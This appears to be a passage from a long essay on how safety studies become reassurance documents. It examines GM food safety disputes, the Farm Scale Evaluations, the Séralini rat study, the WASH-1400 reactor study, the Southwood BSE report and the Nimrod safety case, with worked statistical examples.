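In October 1999 Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer criticised substantial equivalence in the journal Nature. IATP quotes them as calling it "a commercial and political judgment masquerading as if it were a scientific one". According to edie's *GM update food safety tests misguided say scientists*, their main argument was that scientists cannot reliably predict whether a food is toxic from its chemical composition. For example, researchers have studied the chemistry of grapes in great detail and still cannot explain how a grape's genes produce its flavour. Millstone and his colleagues wanted modified foods to pass toxicity tests like those for new drugs. They also thought Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soybean had undergone too few tests, and that the new gene and the herbicide together might have made the plant toxic.

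Several scientists replied in Nature the following week, as Radford (1999) reported in the Guardian. Anthony Trewavas and Christopher Leaver objected that the same argument would require testing every conventional variety with every herbicide, fertiliser and disease, so that "we would be drowning in toxicity tests". Peter Kearns of the OECD and Paul Mayers of Health Canada answered the charge of commercial motives by pointing out that 60 experts from 19 countries had produced the concept two years before any modified food reached the shops. This weakens the suggestion that companies invented it, but governments that wanted a biotechnology industry could have had a similar bias. Miller (1999) added that the critics misunderstood the term and overlooked existing rules for new foods.

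Drug-style tests are also hard to apply to whole foods. Toxicologists usually feed animals far more of a chemical than any person would consume, then set a limit well below the harmful dose. They can't feed a rat a hundred times its normal intake of potatoes, and a diet of only potatoes would make it ill anyway. Regulators also did more than compare ingredients. Before British advisers cleared the Monsanto soybean, they considered a toxicity test of the new protein in mice, evidence that the protein breaks down quickly after people eat it, and measurements of known soya allergens.

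Derek Burke, a former chairman of the British committee that reviewed genetically modified foods, argued that 300 million Americans had been eating them "with no sign of a problem". This was good evidence against a common, fast-acting poison but much weaker evidence against a slow or rare illness, because the United States did not require labels that would have told doctors which patients had eaten modified food.

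Millstone and his colleagues seem right that a chemical match with a conventional crop cannot rule out an unexpected toxin, since the comparison covers only the substances that someone chose to measure. Trewavas and Leaver also seem right that unexpected toxins are equally hard to rule out in conventional crops, which usually reach the market with no safety tests. The dispute depended on how often each kind of breeding produces harmful surprises, and neither side had good data. Pelletier lists cases where genetic modification unintentionally raised vitamin B6 in rice by 50%, or natural toxins in potatoes by 16 to 88%, but the studies did not show whether such changes were more common than in ordinary breeding.

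### Britain's split fields

The British government agreed with industry to delay commercial planting while researchers studied how modified crops affected farmland wildlife. Ecologists from three research institutes ran the main trials, the Farm Scale Evaluations, on working farms from 2000 to 2002. They tested beet, maize and spring-sown oilseed rape, all modified to survive a herbicide that kills most other plants. Conservationists feared that farmers would use the herbicide to remove so many weeds that insects and birds would go hungry.

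The researchers split each field in two and chose at random which half would get the modified crop. The farmer sprayed that half with the matching herbicide and managed the other half as usual. Both halves had similar soil, weather and history, so a consistent difference between them was probably due to the crop and its management.

Before the main trials began, the researchers stated a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that their data would have to contradict. It was that managing the modified crops had the same effect on wild plants and invertebrates as managing conventional ones. For each group of species, they compared the counts in the two halves of every field as

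d = log₁₀(count in modified half) − log₁₀(count in conventional half)

and converted the average of d back into a ratio, 10^d. A ratio of 1 meant no difference, and 0.5 meant half as many in the modified crop.

They also calculated the trial's *statistical power*, the chance that it would detect a real difference of a given size. About 60 fields for each crop, they found, should usually be enough to reveal a 1.5-fold difference. A simplified calculation shows why. If d typically varies by an amount s from field to field, its average over n fields has an error of about s/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect must be about 2.8 times that error. A 1.5-fold difference is 0.176 on the logarithmic scale, so the largest variation that 60 fields could cope with is

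s = 0.176 × √60 / 2.8 ≈ 0.49

This allows the ratio in a single field to typically be three times higher or lower than the average. With only 10 fields, it could be no more than about 1.6 times higher or lower. Planning the trial's size this way mattered because a small study often finds no significant difference even when there is one, and its sponsors can then report "no evidence of harm".

The Royal Society published the results together, in eight papers on 16 October 2003, so nobody could announce the favourable result for one crop without the unfavourable ones for the others.

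| | Beet | Spring oilseed rape | Maize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide on modified half | Glyphosate | Glufosinate | Glufosinate |
| Weed mass and seeds shed, compared with conventional half | One-sixth to one-third | One-sixth to one-third | 82% more mass, 87% more seeds |
| Weed seeds later found in the soil | About 20% fewer | About 20% fewer | No detectable difference |
| Bees and butterflies | Fewer of both | Fewer butterflies | More at some times of year |

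The modified beet and rape had more springtails, tiny animals that live on decaying plants, because the herbicide killed weeds when they were larger, which left more dead material. A later trial of winter-sown rape, published in 2005, found more grass weeds in the modified crop but fewer broad-leaved weeds, bees and butterflies.

### Objections to the trials

Supporters of the technology objected that the trials had tested weed control, not the inserted gene. This is correct, since a conventionally bred crop that tolerated the same herbicide could have had the same effect. But farmers would buy the seed to use the herbicide, so regulators needed to know the effects of the two together. The trials left out other questions, including whether the food was safe and whether the modified crops yielded more.

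The maize result had a more serious weakness. Most farmers had sprayed their conventional maize with atrazine or a related herbicide, which kills weeds very effectively and persists in the soil. Modified maize had compared well with this practice, but the European Union decided to withdraw atrazine in the same month that the results appeared. The trial's statisticians reanalysed the data and reported in Nature in 2004 that the ban would reduce modified maize's advantage but not eliminate it. Their estimate was less certain than the original result because it relied on the minority of fields where farmers had used other herbicides.

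The researchers had chosen the size of difference they wanted to detect, but nobody had decided how large a difference would be unacceptable. A 1.5-fold drop in weeds could be trivial or disastrous for farmland birds. Government advisers had to make that judgment after seeing the data. In January 2004 they advised that growing the modified beet and rape the way they were grown in the trials would harm wildlife, but that growing the maize that way would not.

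In March the government opposed commercial planting of the beet and rape and approved the maize in principle. It required growers to manage the maize as in the trials, or in another way that would not harm wildlife, and asked for further research on what would replace atrazine. Days earlier a parliamentary committee had called the maize comparison an inadequate basis for approval. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it at the end of the month, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

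The Farm Scale Evaluations are the clearest example of a risk investigation among the cases so far. Industry had helped to supply the seed and find the farms, but the trials found that two of the three modified crops were worse for wildlife than conventional ones. The third was not, which disappointed campaigners who had expected every modified crop to harm wildlife.

### Two hundred rats in Caen

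In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini of the University of Caen and his colleagues published a study in Food and Chemical Toxicology of NK603, a Monsanto maize that tolerates the herbicide Roundup. Newspapers around the world printed their photographs of rats with large tumours. Kenya banned imports of modified food two months later.

The team divided 100 male and 100 female rats into groups of 10. For each sex, one group was the control. Three groups ate diets containing 11, 22 or 33% NK603, three ate the same proportions of NK603 that farmers had sprayed with Roundup, and three drank water containing Roundup. The experiment lasted two years, which was a strength because industry feeding studies usually last 90 days and could miss diseases that develop slowly.

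The groups were too small for the conclusions. Two of the 10 control females died before the average lifespan of the controls, compared with seven of 10 in the worst group fed modified maize. Suppose the diet made no difference and nine of these 20 rats were going to die early anyway. Chance alone would put seven or more of them in the treated group about 3.5% of the time. But the team had six groups of females on modified maize. Treating the comparisons as independent, the chance that at least one would look this bad is

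1 − (1 − 0.035)⁶ ≈ 19%

This figure is rough because all the groups shared one set of controls. The rats were Sprague-Dawleys, a strain that often develops tumours in old age without any treatment. The harm did not increase steadily with the dose. International guidelines recommend at least 50 animals of each sex per group for cancer studies. The European Food Safety Authority judged the study's design and analysis too poor for use in a risk assessment.

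Séralini replied that his experiment was a general toxicity study, and that Monsanto had analysed blood from only 10 rats per group in its own 90-day test. The comparison doesn't make his conclusion any better supported. But if 10 rats per group are too few to establish harm, they are also too few to rule it out, which counts against treating the Monsanto study as strong evidence of safety.

The question of whether a study could have come out differently applies to alarming studies as well as reassuring ones. The team used so few rats, so many treated groups and a strain so prone to tumours that it would probably have had some alarming photographs even if the maize was harmless. Séralini also had a position to defend. He led the scientific council of a group critical of modified crops, and a book and a film about the research came out the same month as the paper. Journalists who wanted an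 early copy of the paper had to promise not to show it to other scientists, so the first articles appeared without independent comment.

The journal retracted the paper in November 2013 because its editor considered the results inconclusive, though the editor had found no evidence of fraud. Critics of the retraction objected that inconclusive results are not a normal reason to retract, and noted that the journal had appointed a former Monsanto scientist as an associate editor earlier that year. Environmental Sciences Europe republished the study with its raw data in 2014. Outsiders could then check the analysis, but the study was still limited by its small groups.

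### The larger rat study

The European Union then funded a project called G-TwYST (Genetically modified plants Two Year Safety Testing) to examine the question properly. The researchers published draft plans, invited comments from companies, campaigners and other scientists, and replied to the comments before starting. Critics could therefore object to the methods before anyone knew which side the results would favour.

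G-TwYST fed rats diets with 11% or 33% NK603, grown with or without Roundup, and used 50 animals of each sex per group for the two-year cancer study. If 20% of untreated rats died early, a study with 10 per group would have an 80% chance of detecting harm only if the diet raised early deaths to roughly 80%. With 50 per group, a rise to about 46% would give the same chance of detection, but the study could still miss a considerably smaller increase.

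The team announced in 2018 that it had found no adverse effects from the maize, and published the details in 2019. G-TwYST left some of Séralini's claims unsettled, because it used a strain of rat less prone to tumours and did not test Roundup in drinking water. But its results do show that the maize is very unlikely to cause the dramatic harm Séralini attributed to it. A separate six-month French study of NK603 also found no harm.

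### How the National Academies treated the critics

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a review of two decades of evidence. The 20-member committee heard 80 speakers, including prominent opponents of the technology, and read more than 700 public comments. It also published a guide showing where it had responded to them in the report. Critics could therefore see far more easily than with the FDA's 1992 review whether their points had been answered or only acknowledged.

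The committee found no substantiated evidence that foods from the modified crops then on sale were less safe than conventional ones. Besides animal experiments and chemical comparisons, it examined long-term trends in cancer, obesity, kidney disease and several other conditions. It compared the United States and Canada, where people had eaten modified foods since the 1990s, with western Europe, where people had eaten very little. It found no differences in the trends that suggested modified foods were causing harm. The two populations differ in many other ways, so the comparison could not rule out a small effect, but it was a better test than observing that Americans appeared healthy.

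The committee also reported findings less welcome to the industry. It saw no sign that genetic modification had sped up the long-term growth in American crop yields, and it called herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. It recommended that researchers decide before an animal test how large a difference would matter biologically, and that publicly trusted teams follow up ambiguous results. G-TwYST was already doing much of what the committee recommended.

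In 2017 Sheldon Krimsky, the policy scholar who had criticised the Falmouth summary, and his colleague Tim Schwab reported that six of the committee's 20 members had financial conflicts of interest, such as patents or industry funding, that the published report did not disclose. This is a reason to check the committee's reasoning more closely, and the record of submissions and replies makes that easier than usual.

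Since 2016, the evidence on food has mostly strengthened the committee's conclusion, chiefly through longer rat studies. The environmental finding has held up less well. The committee had found no conclusive proof that modified crops caused environmental problems, but in 2017 American farmers began widely spraying dicamba, a herbicide that can evaporate and drift, on new soybeans and cotton that tolerate it. Weed scientists estimated that it damaged 3.6 million acres of other soybeans that year, and federal courts threw out the government's approvals for this use in 2020 and again in 2024. As in the British trials, the herbicide sprayed on the crop caused the damage, and food safety tests on the beans could not have revealed it.

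## The 1975 reactor study and the 1989 report on mad cow disease

As Sherwood Gorbach's letter about the Falmouth workshop circulated, a finding about epidemics turned into a general assurance of safety. Something similar happened with two larger studies, one of American nuclear reactors and one of a brain disease in British cattle. Both studies included serious doubts, but the people who presented the results to the public passed on little except the conclusion.

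### Why the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a probability

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory told Congress that a severe accident at a nuclear power station could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, called the probability "exceedingly low" but admitted that nobody knew what it was. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that a 1965 update estimated even worse consequences, because reactors had grown, and that the Commission did not publish it. One estimate of the probability was a major accident in every 500 years of reactor operation, while another was one in 100 million years or longer.

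By 1972 opponents of nuclear power were quoting the 1957 figures constantly, and some members of Congress wanted to break up the Commission. The Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely accidents were as well as how bad they would be. Its general manager hoped the new study would "bury" the old one. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser, asked himself, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

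The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor regulation in January 1975, concedes in a later history that some officials wanted to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters. FOE's *"Rasmussen Report" Is Demolished By Union of Concerned Scientists*, an article by campaigners, goes further, accusing the Atomic Energy Commission of deliberately skewing the study toward a "predetermined conclusion".

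The written charge was more open than that. The team was to "try to reach some meaningful conclusions about the risks" and to set out the uncertainties and unsolved problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) also gave an unwelcome estimate of the chance of a core melting, about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. That was 50 times the often-quoted figure of one in a million, although the study called it only "somewhat higher". A team writing only what its sponsor wanted would be unlikely to have chosen that figure.

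The study's staffing was less independent. Saul Levine, a Commission employee, ran it from day to day, and most of the work took place at the Commission's headquarters. The study took about 60 people three years and cost $4 million.

### From a failed part to a melted core

No American commercial reactor of the type studied had melted its core, so the team could not estimate the risk by counting accidents. It started instead with parts that fail often enough for engineers to keep records, such as pumps, valves and switches, and combined their failure rates using two kinds of diagram.

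A *fault tree* works backward from the failure of a system to its possible causes. In the study's own simplified example, a reactor's emergency systems need alternating current to drive the equipment and direct current to switch it on. Losing either is enough to disable them. If each fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing power is very nearly

0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002

Where a backup exists, power is lost only if both supplies fail, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure instead of adding them. Alternating current can come from the outside grid or from diesel generators on the site. If the grid is down 1 time in 100 and the generators fail to start 1 time in 10, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the figure in the sum above.

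An *event tree* works forward from a first mishap. Suppose a large cooling pipe at a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking in a given year. If the emergency cooling has no power, the core will melt. The yearly chance of this sequence is

0.0001 × 0.002 = 2 × 10⁻⁷

or 1 in 5 million. Rasmussen's team traced thousands of such sequences, added up the important ones, and then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data to estimate the number of casualties.

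The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent. A storm that brings down the grid might also flood the generators, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. If the generators fail half the time when the grid does, the chance of losing alternating current rises from 0.001 to 0.005, and the whole accident becomes three times as likely. Wrongly assuming independence matters more when a design has more backups. Three safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100 would all fail together one time in a million if they were independent, but a single fire that destroys all three may be far more likely.

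### Reactors and meteorites

Far more people read the roughly 12-page executive summary than the technical volumes, which made a stack nearly a foot thick. The summary's most memorable passage compared the risk from 100 reactors with more familiar dangers.

| Event in the United States | Yearly chance of 100 or more deaths | Yearly chance of 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 |
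| Fire | 1 in 7 | 1 in 200 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |
| Airplane crash | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Meteorite | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The summary also put an individual's yearly risk of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a road accident.

These figures count only people who would die within about a year of the accident, so they leave out deaths from cancers that radiation can cause decades later. For an accident with a one-in-a-million yearly chance at any given reactor, another table in the summary gives 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or roughly 5,000 over 30 years. The summary gives fewer than 10 early deaths for an accident of that likelihood. The main graphs show only early deaths but label them "fatalities", although reviewers of the draft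 had repeatedly asked for the label "early fatalities".

The summary included some caveats. A footnote explained which deaths the graphs counted, and notes beneath the graphs said the probabilities could be five times too high or too low. The summary also left the question of whether the risk was acceptable to "a broader segment of society". But readers had to go to the main report to learn that the failure rates of many components were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100, that the study used two reactors to represent all 100, that some earthquake protection had proved deficient, and that nobody could estimate the chance of sabotage. Daniel Ford, a prominent critic of the nuclear industry, wrote in a passage quoted in *Environmental Ethics* that the qualifications "successively drop away" toward the parts meant for the public. His description of the emphasis is fair, though slightly too sweeping.

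Readers of the summary also missed a practical warning. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and routine interruptions, such as a loss of outside power, were together about ten times as likely to end in a meltdown as the sudden rupture of a large pipe, the accident that safety analysts had long concentrated on. The team also found that people were often less reliable than machinery. In some circumstances an operator had a 1 in 100 chance of failing to open a valve by hand, while the valve itself had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stuck shut.

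When the final report came out in October 1975, the new regulator's chairman praised it as "a soundly based and impressive work". The press release repeated that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely than other human activities to produce fatal accidents.

### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall complained to the regulator about the study, especially its summary. In 1977 the regulator appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study a "conscientious and honest effort" and its method sound. The method had already exposed a valve problem that was the largest contributor to meltdown risk in one type of reactor, and engineers had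 dealt with it.

The reviewers could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that its error bounds were "greatly understated". When an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Lewis whether the findings might be right even though no one could measure whether they were, he replied, "That's exactly right".

The largest American reactors had by then run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the same reasoning that applied to harmless clones of bacteria, the risk for each reactor was at most about 3 in 300, or 1 in 100, a year. Confidence in any lower figure, including 1 in 20,000, had to come from the calculation. One reviewer, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify much confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

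Common-cause failures were a large part of the problem. Suppose two safety systems each fail 1 time in 1,000. They will both fail 1 time in 1 million if they are independent, and 1 time in 1,000 if they always fail together. When the team did not know which was closer to the truth, it sometimes multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which here gives about 1 in 32,000. Lewis and colleagues rejected this as incorrect. Nothing about the machinery puts the true probability at that point between the two extremes.

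A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, seven months before the final report, had shown how badly such calculations could go wrong. It burned through cables that served several safety systems. A reader of WASH-1400 would not have picked out fire as an important danger. An appendix to the final report calculated that the fire had carried about a 1 in 300 chance of a meltdown. The calculation treated the failure of four relief valves as random, although all four stopped working because their shared air supply ran out. The reviewers noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just travelled 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next one.

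Other errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The study gave operators little credit for improvising, which is how the staff at Browns Ferry saved the reactor. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on assessments by the electricity industry's research institute, concludes that the study understated the risk by at most a factor of four and probably overstated it quite a bit. The industry had an interest in that conclusion, but the Lewis review does not refute it.

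The reviewers were harsher about how the team had handled criticism. The team had circulated a draft in August 1974 and received about 90 letters. Even the Atomic Energy Commission's own regulatory staff included a section of reservations about the method in its *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974). One outside reviewer later counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and found 34 of them still in the final version. When critics raised the danger of contaminated groundwater, the team answered that radioactive strontium in a small river would stay well below the permitted level. Lewis and his colleagues used the study's own numbers and found that it would reach ten times that level.

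They called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report" and found its tone "generally soothing". Lewis told the regulator that the summary was a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should not have been attached to the study. This seems right, since much of the technical work was a genuine investigation, while the summary was closer to a reassurance document.

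### The withdrawal and Three Mile Island

On 18 January 1979 the regulator accepted the criticisms. Its chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary (Hendrie, 1979). The regulator no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable, though it supported wider use of the method. It ordered its staff to send the Lewis review to every known recipient of the study and to include the review with any copies distributed in future.

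Brookhaven made no comparable effort after revising its collider report. Even so, the correction to the reactor study came too late for Congress's decision to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission had told Congress in 1972 that the study would inform its advice on the act. Congress extended the act in December 1975, two months after the press release and three years before the retraction.

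Ten weeks after the retraction, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The accident combined a routine interruption, a small leak and human error, all of which the body of WASH-1400 had identified as important. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's research and rules gave these three dangers too little attention. Wellock writes that the accident helped restore the study's reputation, because the study had identified the weaknesses "prophetically".

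Three Mile Island is weaker evidence about the study's central estimate, a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per reactor per year. At that rate, the chance of a meltdown within about 300 reactor-years was only 1.5%. At the study's upper limit of 3 in 10,000, it was about 9%. This suggests that the central estimate was too low, but one event cannot show by how much. The accident released little radioactivity and caused no known deaths, which fits the study's finding that most meltdowns would harm few people.

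### The Southwood report

In November 1986 British government vets identified a new disease, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), which makes tiny holes in the brains of cattle. Newspapers called it mad cow disease because sick animals stagger and become nervous before they die. The vets soon suspected that the cause was cattle feed containing the ground-up remains of other animals.

In April 1988 the government asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party of four scientists that would advise on the implications of BSE. This assignment left them free to report a danger to people. At the time, farmers could still sell cattle with symptoms for food. After their first meeting in June, the scientists recommended destroying these cattle, and ministers introduced the policy in August.

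The working party published its report in February 1989. It based its reasoning on scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that people had lived with for at least two centuries without any sign that it harmed them. If BSE was scrapie that had passed to cattle through their feed, it would probably be harmless to people too. But an infection can change which species it attacks after it moves into a new host, and the scientists had no direct evidence about BSE.

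The 1989 report on mad cow disease concluded that it was "most unlikely" that BSE would affect human health, but warned in the next sentence that if this judgment was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". Decision-makers needed both sentences, because a minister who remembered only the first could easily treat the danger as zero. If "most unlikely" meant a 1% chance and "extremely serious" meant 50,000 deaths, the expected toll would be 500 deaths, enough to justify expensive precautions.

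The report had faults of its own. It advised manufacturers to keep cattle offal, such as brain and spinal cord, out of baby food, but recommended no such protection for everyone else. Cattle could carry BSE for years before they showed symptoms, so destroying only the visibly sick ones left many infected animals in the food supply. Southwood told New Scientist in 1996 that the group had considered a wider ban "a no-goer", because the agriculture ministry already found its proposals revolutionary. The group may therefore have limited its advice to suit the people who had asked for it. The report also predicted at most about 20,000 cases in cattle, but Britain eventually confirmed more than 180,000.

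### Seven years of reassurance

In November 1989 ministers went further than the working party had asked and banned the riskiest cattle offal from all human food, which probably saved many lives. But they played down the reason for the ban in public. For years they and their officials went on citing the Southwood report as if it had scientifically established that the risk was remote. They rarely mentioned the warning, or that the finding was a provisional judgment by four people with very little data.

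In May 1990 vets announced that a domestic cat had died of a disease like BSE. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the death was a reason to doubt the comparison with sheep. Within days the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The government's chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, said beef could "be eaten safely by everyone". In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was "no conceivable risk" from the beef then on sale.

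The reassurance also weakened the offal ban, which ministers were relying on to make beef safe. Slaughterhouse workers had to remove every piece of spinal cord from each carcass, a tedious job that seemed pointless if beef was safe anyway. Inspectors who made unannounced visits in 1995 found carcasses with spinal cord still attached.

On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told Parliament that doctors had found a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in ten people. They were all under 42, unusually young for the disease. The government's scientific advisers thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban. The European Union banned exports of British beef a week later. The new disease has killed 178 people in Britain and more than 50 elsewhere. Some early forecasts were far higher, at tens of thousands or more.

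### What the Phillips Inquiry found

A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips concluded in October 2000 that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". It found that ministers and officials honestly believed the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry called their "campaign of reassurance" a mistake and said it left the public feeling betrayed in 1996 and damaged trust in later government statements about risk. It also found that the government had failed to explain the possible danger to people to those who had to carry out the precautions.

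The inquiry also criticised the Southwood report, chiefly for not recommending more protection against infected cattle that still looked healthy. It rejected the report's central premise too, concluding that BSE probably did not come from scrapie and that the long record of people eating infected sheep had therefore never been a sound basis for judging the risk from beef. The working party's conclusion is harder to call simply wrong, because "most unlikely" events sometimes happen. The working party was right to warn that it might have misjudged the odds.

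Ministers reasonably feared causing panic. Beef sales collapsed in 1996, and the crisis eventually cost Britain several billion pounds. But their silence about the doubt did not prevent the collapse and probably made it worse, because the first serious official warning many people heard was that the disease had already spread to humans.

The two cases also suggest that an open inquiry can become a reassurance document once other people decide which parts to repeat, and that its authors cannot prevent this by being candid. WASH-1400's most important qualifications were in volumes that few people would open, but a better summary might not have solved the problem. Southwood's group put its warning directly after the reassuring sentence, where any minister could see it, and others still left it out when they repeated the reassurance. Ministers would probably have called beef safe whether Southwood's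 group privately put the danger at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20, so the public could learn much less from their statements than from the report.

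## The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft

The reactor and BSE studies became reassurance documents mainly after they were finished. But the people who prepared a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 mostly assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had listed the hazard that caused the accident, but nobody had properly assessed it.

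### Why British industry adopted safety cases

Safety law used to develop mainly in response to accidents. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the mine's only shaft, suffocating 204 miners. Two years later a law required every seam to have at least two outlets. Inspectors can easily check a rule like this. But Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that rules based on past accidents do not anticipate new ways of going wrong, which matter more as systems become more complex and less like their predecessors.

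Zotov (2021), in *Safety Cases*, traces the safety case to an inquiry into workplace safety, which found that complying with regulations was not enough to make an operation safe. In a safety case, the operator has to explain why its own installation is safe enough, taking into account dangers that no rule mentions. After an explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974 and a toxic release at Seveso, Italy, in 1976, Britain began requiring safety cases in 1984 from manufacturers that used certain dangerous substances.

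The offshore oil industry also adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, made 106 recommendations. According to Thompson and Taylor (2018) in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, the first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator. Wilkinson explains in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that oil rigs and platforms varied so much in design, equipment and ownership that rule-makers could never have kept up. Cullen wanted fixed rules as well, but following them would no longer be considered enough.

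Under 1992 regulations, a company could not operate an offshore installation unless the regulator had accepted its safety case. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Some AI developers have since adopted the method.

### The loss of XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. The first to enter service, in October 1969, had the serial number XV230. After XV230 was lost, the Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. He published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

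Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, describes the last minutes of Nimrod XV230. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft was on a routine mission over Helmand Province, Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing air-to-air refuelling, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke in another compartment. They sent a mayday call and turned toward Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier crew saw XV230 explode at about 3,000 feet. Nobody on board could reach the fire, which was in a part of the lower fuselage that had no automatic extinguishers.

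An RAF board of inquiry concluded that fuel had collected in a compartment beside one of the tanks, where a duct at about 400 degrees ignited it. Haddon-Cave agreed, and thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. The danger had built up in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original hot duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected another duct to it in about 1979, then installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

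### Who wrote the safety case, and who read it

The Nimrod safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to both companies that had introduced the design flaws, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's own Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

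BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that nobody had shown they were under control, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning that they had no risk rating. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open.

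Either of the other two organisations could have found this out by reading the reports. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the work and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The project team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the case as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer. That description omits the ministry's part, since the ministry's own team rated the fatal hazard, H73, as acceptable. In November 2004, while the case was unfinished, a hot duct of the same type burst on another Nimrod, XV227, but the team still did not properly reconsider H73.

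Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper care would have prevented the loss of XV230. Nobody can test this claim, but it is convincing because the people preparing the safety case had already identified the hazard and needed only to finish assessing it.

### "Safe anyway"

According to Haddon-Cave, the work failed because the people doing it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. They came to treat the safety case as a way to document the aircraft's safety. Someone who already believes an aircraft is safe sees an unfinished assessment as missing paperwork rather than a possible fire.

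The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed. When work on the safety case began in 2001, Nimrods had been in service for almost 32 years, but had carried the permanent refuelling equipment for only about 12 of them. The fleet had flown much more intensively since the late 1990s, over Kosovo and later Afghanistan and Iraq. Fuel had also leaked in the 1970s and 1980s without causing a disaster, which made leaks seem normal. By the calculation used for cloned bacteria, a record of, say, 1,000 refuellings without a fire would rule out only a risk greater than about 3 in 1,000 per refuelling.

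The ministry was also reluctant to hear bad news. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a 1998 report by an airworthiness team that warned of too few staff and too many demands on an old aircraft. Notes of a meeting that September dismissed the team's concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". From 2000 the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that an officer's career had once depended on mastering airworthiness, but by 2004 it depended on controlling a budget. The Nimrod's replacement was also late, so a finding that the fleet was unsafe would have left commanders short of aircraft they were using in two wars.

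Most of the people involved seem to have sincerely believed the aircraft was safe, even though BAE Systems misled its customer about the state of the work. Their sincerity is probably why H73 was still in the records, marked as unresolved, where any careful reader could find it.

### Checks that could not find a fire

Haddon-Cave listed twelve faults in military safety cases generally. Some are common failings of official documents, such as excessive length, obscure language and poor value for money. Others helped protect a conclusion the authors had already reached. Most directly, authors argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, which turned their work into "self-fulfilling prophesies". They also wrote mainly to comply with regulations, and tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted.

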